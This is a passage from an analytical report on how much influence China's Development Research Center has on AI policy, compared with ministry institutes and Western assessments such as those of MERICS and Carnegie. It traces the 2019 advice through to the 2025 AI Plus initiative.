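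I-AIIG's most visible achievement is its part in the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. I-AIIG and the Shanghai Qizhi Institute hosted the association's launch in Paris in February 2025, and its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people, concluded that the association's main job was to represent China in talks abroad. In mid-2025 the association appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, while the British institute had more than 100 employees and a budget of £50 million a year.

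The association is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Center for Information Industry Development, another research body under MIIT. Singer and colleagues don't mention the DRC when they discuss the members, so it probably isn't one. The members mostly test models, do technical research or have long experience of talking to foreign AI experts, and the DRC isn't known for any of these. If the DRC isn't a member, we can infer little from that about its influence at home, because the association has few domestic duties.

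### Is the DRC more neutral?

The leadership's best reason to listen to the DRC may be that it belongs to no ministry. Zhao writes that critics often accuse ministries' research institutes of favouring their ministries' interests. CAICT is open to this suspicion because its ministry, MIIT, is responsible for growing China's technology industry, and CAICT itself provides many of the tests and certificates that it tells companies they need. In its safety report, CAICT also thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, which all make AI models, for their help. CAICT's advice may still be good, but officials should expect it to favour solutions that involve CAICT.

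A DRC researcher can more easily tell the premier that a ministry has failed, or that it should lose some of its powers. The DRC's 2019 complaint that China had no top-level mechanism to coordinate AI policy is a mild example. CAICT would find it awkward to recommend a national AI office that took work away from MIIT.

But CASS scholars recommended that office, and CASS is as independent of the ministries as the DRC. University scholars have a similar advantage. Zhao found that officials began to seek out their reports in the early 2010s because they expected more objective criticism, though she also argues that money and promotions have since drawn scholars closer to the Party's needs. And although the DRC is independent of MIIT, it still works for the State Council, which has committed itself to AI Plus.

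The DRC's separation from the ministries also has drawbacks. Ministries and their institutes have the engineers and much of the data. If the DRC uses CAICT's figures, it may also adopt CAICT's bias. The DRC also has no regulator as a direct client. When CAICT finishes a standard, someone at MIIT or the CAC has usually asked for it and can use it. A DRC paper on the same subject goes to leaders, who then have to pass it on to a ministry, perhaps the one it criticises.

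The DRC and CAICT have both written about robots and other embodied AI, which allows a rough comparison. CAICT was at least as frank about the problems, which suggests that ministry institutes don't always promote their industries. Its industry report says that developers have far too little real-world data, that performance can drop sharply in unfamiliar situations, and that humanoid robots still mostly teach, perform and greet visitors. The DRC's forecast of a trillion-yuan market by 2035 was more optimistic, at least in Xinhua's account. This is only one case, and a forecast naturally looks further ahead than an industry survey, but it doesn't support the idea that the DRC is the more sober adviser.

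The DRC's independence is probably most useful when ministries disagree, for instance about who should regulate AI or whether a subsidy has worked. It is much less useful for judging whether a particular model is dangerous, because for that the government needs someone who can test the model.

### Cooperation and competition

The four institutions overlap less than their broad titles suggest, and they often help each other. CAICT thanks CASS's Institute of Law for its support with the safety report, CAICT and Tsinghua are both in the safety association, and Xue Lan has spoken at the DRC's annual forum. On a question such as what to do about AI and jobs, CAICT could measure what the systems can do, CASS could study the workers and draft the law, I-AIIG could compare other countries' policies, and the DRC could estimate the cost to the economy.

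The institutes compete mainly for the attention of China's leaders, and several publish market forecasts. CAICT put China's core AI industry at more than 900 billion yuan (about 125 billion dollars) in 2024 and expected it to pass 1.2 trillion in 2025, while the DRC and the China Center for Information Industry Development have published forecasts for 2035. The three define the industry differently, so officials can probably find a figure to support either a high or a low estimate of its size.

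## How Western analysts judge its influence

The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a research institute in Berlin, regards the DRC as the main source of policy advice inside the Chinese state. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, did not mention the DRC when he traced how China makes its rules for AI. These accounts seem to conflict, but both could well be right, because MERICS and Sheehan studied different policies and used different kinds of evidence.

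### MERICS on rank and access

The DRC is one of four case studies in MERICS's *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, a report on Chinese think tanks. MERICS calls it "the main policy advice organization within the state apparatus" and writes that few other think tanks can match its impact on policy. It also finds the DRC's research thorough and less ideological than the work of the Party's own think tanks.

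MERICS assesses the DRC's influence on economic and social policy. It labels the DRC a "domestic analyst" and lists fiscal, industrial and social strategy and the five-year plans among the DRC's subjects, but its profile doesn't mention AI. It bases its assessment on the DRC's direct line to the State Council, its role in drafting long-term strategy, and its access to data and decision-makers. These are good reasons to expect influence, but MERICS gives no example of a decision that the DRC changed. Applying the assessment to AI also means assuming that the same access gives the DRC as much influence in a technical field.

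MERICS adds that official think tanks have the most direct effect on policy but also work under the tightest control. Their researchers may argue quite freely in private, among the elite. If so, the DRC's published work on AI is probably its most cautious, and outsiders can't tell how much bolder its unpublished work is.

### Sheehan's policy funnel

Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, broke the finished rules down into terms, concepts and requirements, then looked for the origin of each. He found that "algorithmic recommendation" first appeared in state media in 2017, during a Party backlash against ByteDance, whose news apps let software choose what people read. The technology company Tencent popularized "deep synthesis", now the official term for AI-generated media, because it wanted a more innocuous word than "deepfakes". The method works well for a term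 like "deep synthesis" because hardly anyone outside China uses it, so it has few possible sources.

From these histories Sheehan built a model of Chinese rule-making, which he calls a "policy funnel". It has four layers:

- **Real-world roots.** A new technology or event creates a problem, and economic and political conditions limit the possible responses. ChatGPT did this for the rules on generative AI.
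- **Xi Jinping and Party ideology.** These define what the problem is and which answers are acceptable. Xi sets the direction, but he doesn't seem to have managed the AI rules in detail.
- **The "world of ideas".** Scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies argue about solutions.
- **The Party and state bureaucracies.** Ministries and agencies compete to turn the ideas into rules. The CAC won most of the early contests.

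Ideas don't pass through these layers in a fixed order, and Sheehan compares their movement to pinball. When he wrote, most of the activity on AI had been in the last two layers. Among think tanks, he singles out CAICT as particularly influential and praises I-AIIG for its sophisticated reports on how other countries govern algorithms. He does not mention the DRC anywhere in the running text.

This is less damaging to the DRC than it looks, because Sheehan covers national documents that mainly regulate AI or algorithms and leaves out those that mainly promote the industry. (He does list the 2017 national plan, because it includes a timetable for regulation.) The DRC writes mostly about industry and growth, so its advice is most likely to matter in the documents he excluded. He also notes that the State Council had not been involved in the recent AI regulations, which the CAC drafted. As the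 State Council's adviser, the DRC would therefore have had little reason to take part.

Sheehan's method also favours people who argue in public. A DRC report that went straight to the premier would bypass most of the "world of ideas" and might leave no distinctive term to trace. Still, Sheehan found CAICT, which also did much of its work for regulators out of public view. His silence about the DRC is therefore fair evidence that it had no large part in the first AI regulations, but weak evidence about its role in AI policy as a whole.

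### Carnegie on the DeepSeek era

A later Carnegie paper covers promotion as well as regulation. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, divide Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods:

| Period | Policy | Leading bodies |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Heavy investment, few rules | Science ministry |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Crackdown on technology companies, first binding rules | CAC |
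| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Looser rules, to catch up after ChatGPT | CAC and the National Development and Reform Commission |
| From early 2025 | Undecided between growth and control | Not yet clear |

Some Western analysts argue that China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel weak. Until 2025, the economy and the country's technological position had favored the same choice. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which put China at the frontier of AI while growth at home was still poor. The leadership had to weigh its technological strength, which favored tighter control, against the weak economy, which favored looser control.

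Singer and Sheehan describe the rise of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, rather than the DRC, though an economic adviser ought to be useful at such a time. The two bodies have similar English names, but the NDRC, unlike the DRC, can issue policies and coordinate other ministries. It was the second of seven signatories to the 2023 rules on generative AI, after the CAC, and the order of signatures is one measure of standing in the Chinese bureaucracy. It has also tried to have new regulations assessed for their effect on the economy and on business confidence. One might expect the DRC to do this work, but the NDRC has its own research institutes to help with it.

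The main text of this paper doesn't name the DRC either. We shouldn't make much of this omission, because Singer and Sheehan concentrate on ministries and don't name CAICT or I-AIIG in the main text.

### What foreign translators choose

Many foreign analysts know Chinese AI policy through translations, a large share of which come from two American projects, DigiChina and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). DigiChina, which the last two sections drew on, became a joint project of Stanford University and the think tank New America in 2019. CSET is a policy research organisation at Georgetown University. Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET* describes one of its recent translations.

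Both projects give priority to official policy. Four specialists in Chinese technology policy translated the State Council's 2017 AI plan for DigiChina, one of its first major translations. DigiChina also translates laws, company strategies and commentary by policymakers. The choice of text sometimes depends on one person's interest. Part of Tan's 2018 lecture to the legislature first appeared in ChinAI, a newsletter edited by the researcher Jeff Ding, and DigiChina published the complete version under a title that described it as what top officials were hearing.

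CSET begins each translation with a short summary, identifies the author, and links to the Chinese original and an archived copy. Footnotes explain difficult terms. When the science ministry named a group of AI experts, CSET translated the announcement and added public information on each member's background. Notes like these would help a foreign reader judge how much weight a DRC paper carries.

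Neither DigiChina nor CSET seems to have translated a DRC report on AI. Their AI translations are mostly of government policy and work by scholars, including draft laws. Limited access is probably part of the reason. The DRC's English pages for its AI reports offer only abstracts, and translators can't get its internal reports.

A translation shows that foreigners were interested in a text and could get hold of it, but not that the text mattered in Beijing. Chinese ministries issued the *Guiding Opinions on Accelerating Scenario Innovation*, a policy on finding practical uses for AI, in summer 2022. CSET's translation is dated November 2025, when the policy had been in force for more than three years. The State Council had published AI Plus three months earlier, which very likely made the policy interesting to foreigners.

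*Chinese Assessments of AI*, a collection from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, is an even clearer example. In it, Arcesati and Creemers comment on four newly translated texts about AI. One is a CAICT white paper, another, on ChatGPT and national security, is by a journalism professor and a master's student, and none is by the DRC. The DRC's absence does not show that it has less influence on the cabinet than the writers who were included.

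### The 2019 advice and AI Plus

AI Plus is a better place to look for the DRC's influence than the CAC's rules, since it is the cabinet's own plan for using AI in the economy. As late as July 2025, Singer and Sheehan called it a "policy meme", a rallying cry that did not set out who would do what, and traced it to the earlier Internet Plus campaign. The following month, the State Council (2025) issued a detailed text for it, covering science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. It wants smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

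We can compare this with two DRC papers from July 2019. The first, a joint report by Zhang and Wang, found Chinese AI weak in its foundations and urged patience. Zhang Xin finished the second alone eleven days later. *Essential Features of Artificial Intelligence and the Impact on China's Economy* (Zhang 2019) used a general equilibrium model, which simulates how a change in one industry affects the rest of the economy through prices and demand, and found clear short-term benefits from AI. This differs slightly from the joint report, which had said that AI's short-term contribution might be limited. But Zhang still expected only moderate growth in AI for a long time.

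| Subject | DRC researchers in 2019 | AI Plus in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | Too little investment | Strengthen basic theory and explore several technical paths |
| Skilled people | Weak training | Teach AI at every level and use stock options to keep talent |
| Data | Agencies slow to connect their data | Build good datasets and settle property rights and copyright |
| Coordination | No top-level mechanism | The NDRC coordinates |
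| Regulation | Imperfect rules, privacy leaks, ethical risks | Improve laws, ethical codes and security assessments, with no mention of privacy |
| Jobs | Too early for a basic income or a robot tax | Skills training and assessment of risks to employment |
| Pace | A "rational short-term goal", with general use out of sight | More than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030 |

The two sides agree on most of these subjects, at least in outline, but almost any expert would have asked for more basic research and better training. A task force supported by the Chinese Academy of Sciences had produced *Recommendations for the Development of the AI Industry in China* (2019) five months before the DRC papers.

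The government had also set out its own AI strategy in the State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). The science ministry was already funding basic research under that plan, which also included a timetable for regulation. The United States Studies Centre (USSC) in Sydney sees AI Plus as a continuation of the same strategy. The DRC's researchers and the drafters of AI Plus could both have taken their ideas from the 2017 plan, so we would expect about this much agreement even if no drafter had read a DRC report.

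Shared phrases have the same problem. Ma (2018), a researcher at the DRC's Enterprise Research Institute, listed "rich application scenarios" among China's advantages in AI, along with its huge population and plentiful venture capital. Seven years later the State Council based AI Plus on China's data, its complete industrial system and its "extensive application scenarios". The similarity is weak evidence of DRC influence, because ministries had issued a whole policy about AI scenarios by 2022 and the phrase is now common, which makes it far harder to trace than "deep synthesis".

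Advisers can also pick up phrases from the government. The day after the State Council released its AI Plus initiative, Wang Yiming, the former deputy head of the DRC, praised it in China Daily's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025). He said China's advantages included abundant data, a complete industrial system and rich application scenarios, almost exactly the list the State Council had given. He was speaking as vice-chairman of another think tank, the China Center for International Economic Exchanges.

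The DRC's most distinctive advice in 2019 was to be patient, and AI Plus differs from it most on this point. Zhang thought general application of AI would be hard to achieve in the foreseeable future, while the State Council wants it almost everywhere by 2030. This doesn't show that the cabinet rejected the DRC's advice, because ChatGPT and DeepSeek had appeared in the meantime, and by autumn 2025 the DRC was itself making optimistic forecasts about robots. The targets may also be easier to meet than they sound, because the State Council doesn't define the penetration rate and counts AI-powered phones and computers as smart devices. A fair test would compare AI Plus with whatever the DRC told the cabinet in the year before August 2025, but any such advice is still internal.

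### Who drafted and explained AI Plus

No published account seems to give the DRC a part in drafting AI Plus. The text doesn't list its drafters, but it puts the NDRC in charge of coordination, and NDRC people did much of the work of explaining it to the public. For example, Huo Fupeng, who runs the NDRC's centre for innovation-driven development, wrote an article about it with Tsinghua professor Zhang Yaqin for the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, on 27 August (Zhang and Huo, 2025).

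Two days later, the NDRC held a press conference. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese technical standards, NDRC official Zhang Kailin promised detailed plans for key industries, more "AI vouchers" for computing power, and sites where companies could test applications. China Daily quoted experts including the president of the State Information Center, which belongs to the NDRC, and a CAICT researcher, but nobody then working at the DRC.

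That is slightly surprising because, as MERICS points out, the Party expects its high-end think tanks to explain policy to the public. It counts a little against the idea that the DRC led the drafting. But a ministry naturally puts forward its own people to explain a programme it coordinates, and DRC researchers may have written about AI Plus elsewhere.

The follow-up policies do not help in judging the DRC's influence. Eight bodies, including the CAC, the NDRC and the commerce ministry, issued MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). The DRC was not one of them, but it has no power to issue policy, so it would not have signed even if it had written the whole document.

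A year later, the NDRC's researchers were still the ones explaining cabinet policy on AI. On 29 June 2026 a State Council meeting heard a report on AI development, then called for larger computing clusters, better data and safety rules that vary with the type and level of risk. Xinhua did not say who gave the report, but it quoted two experts on the meeting's decisions, one from the NDRC's Academy of Macroeconomic Research and one from the State Information Center.
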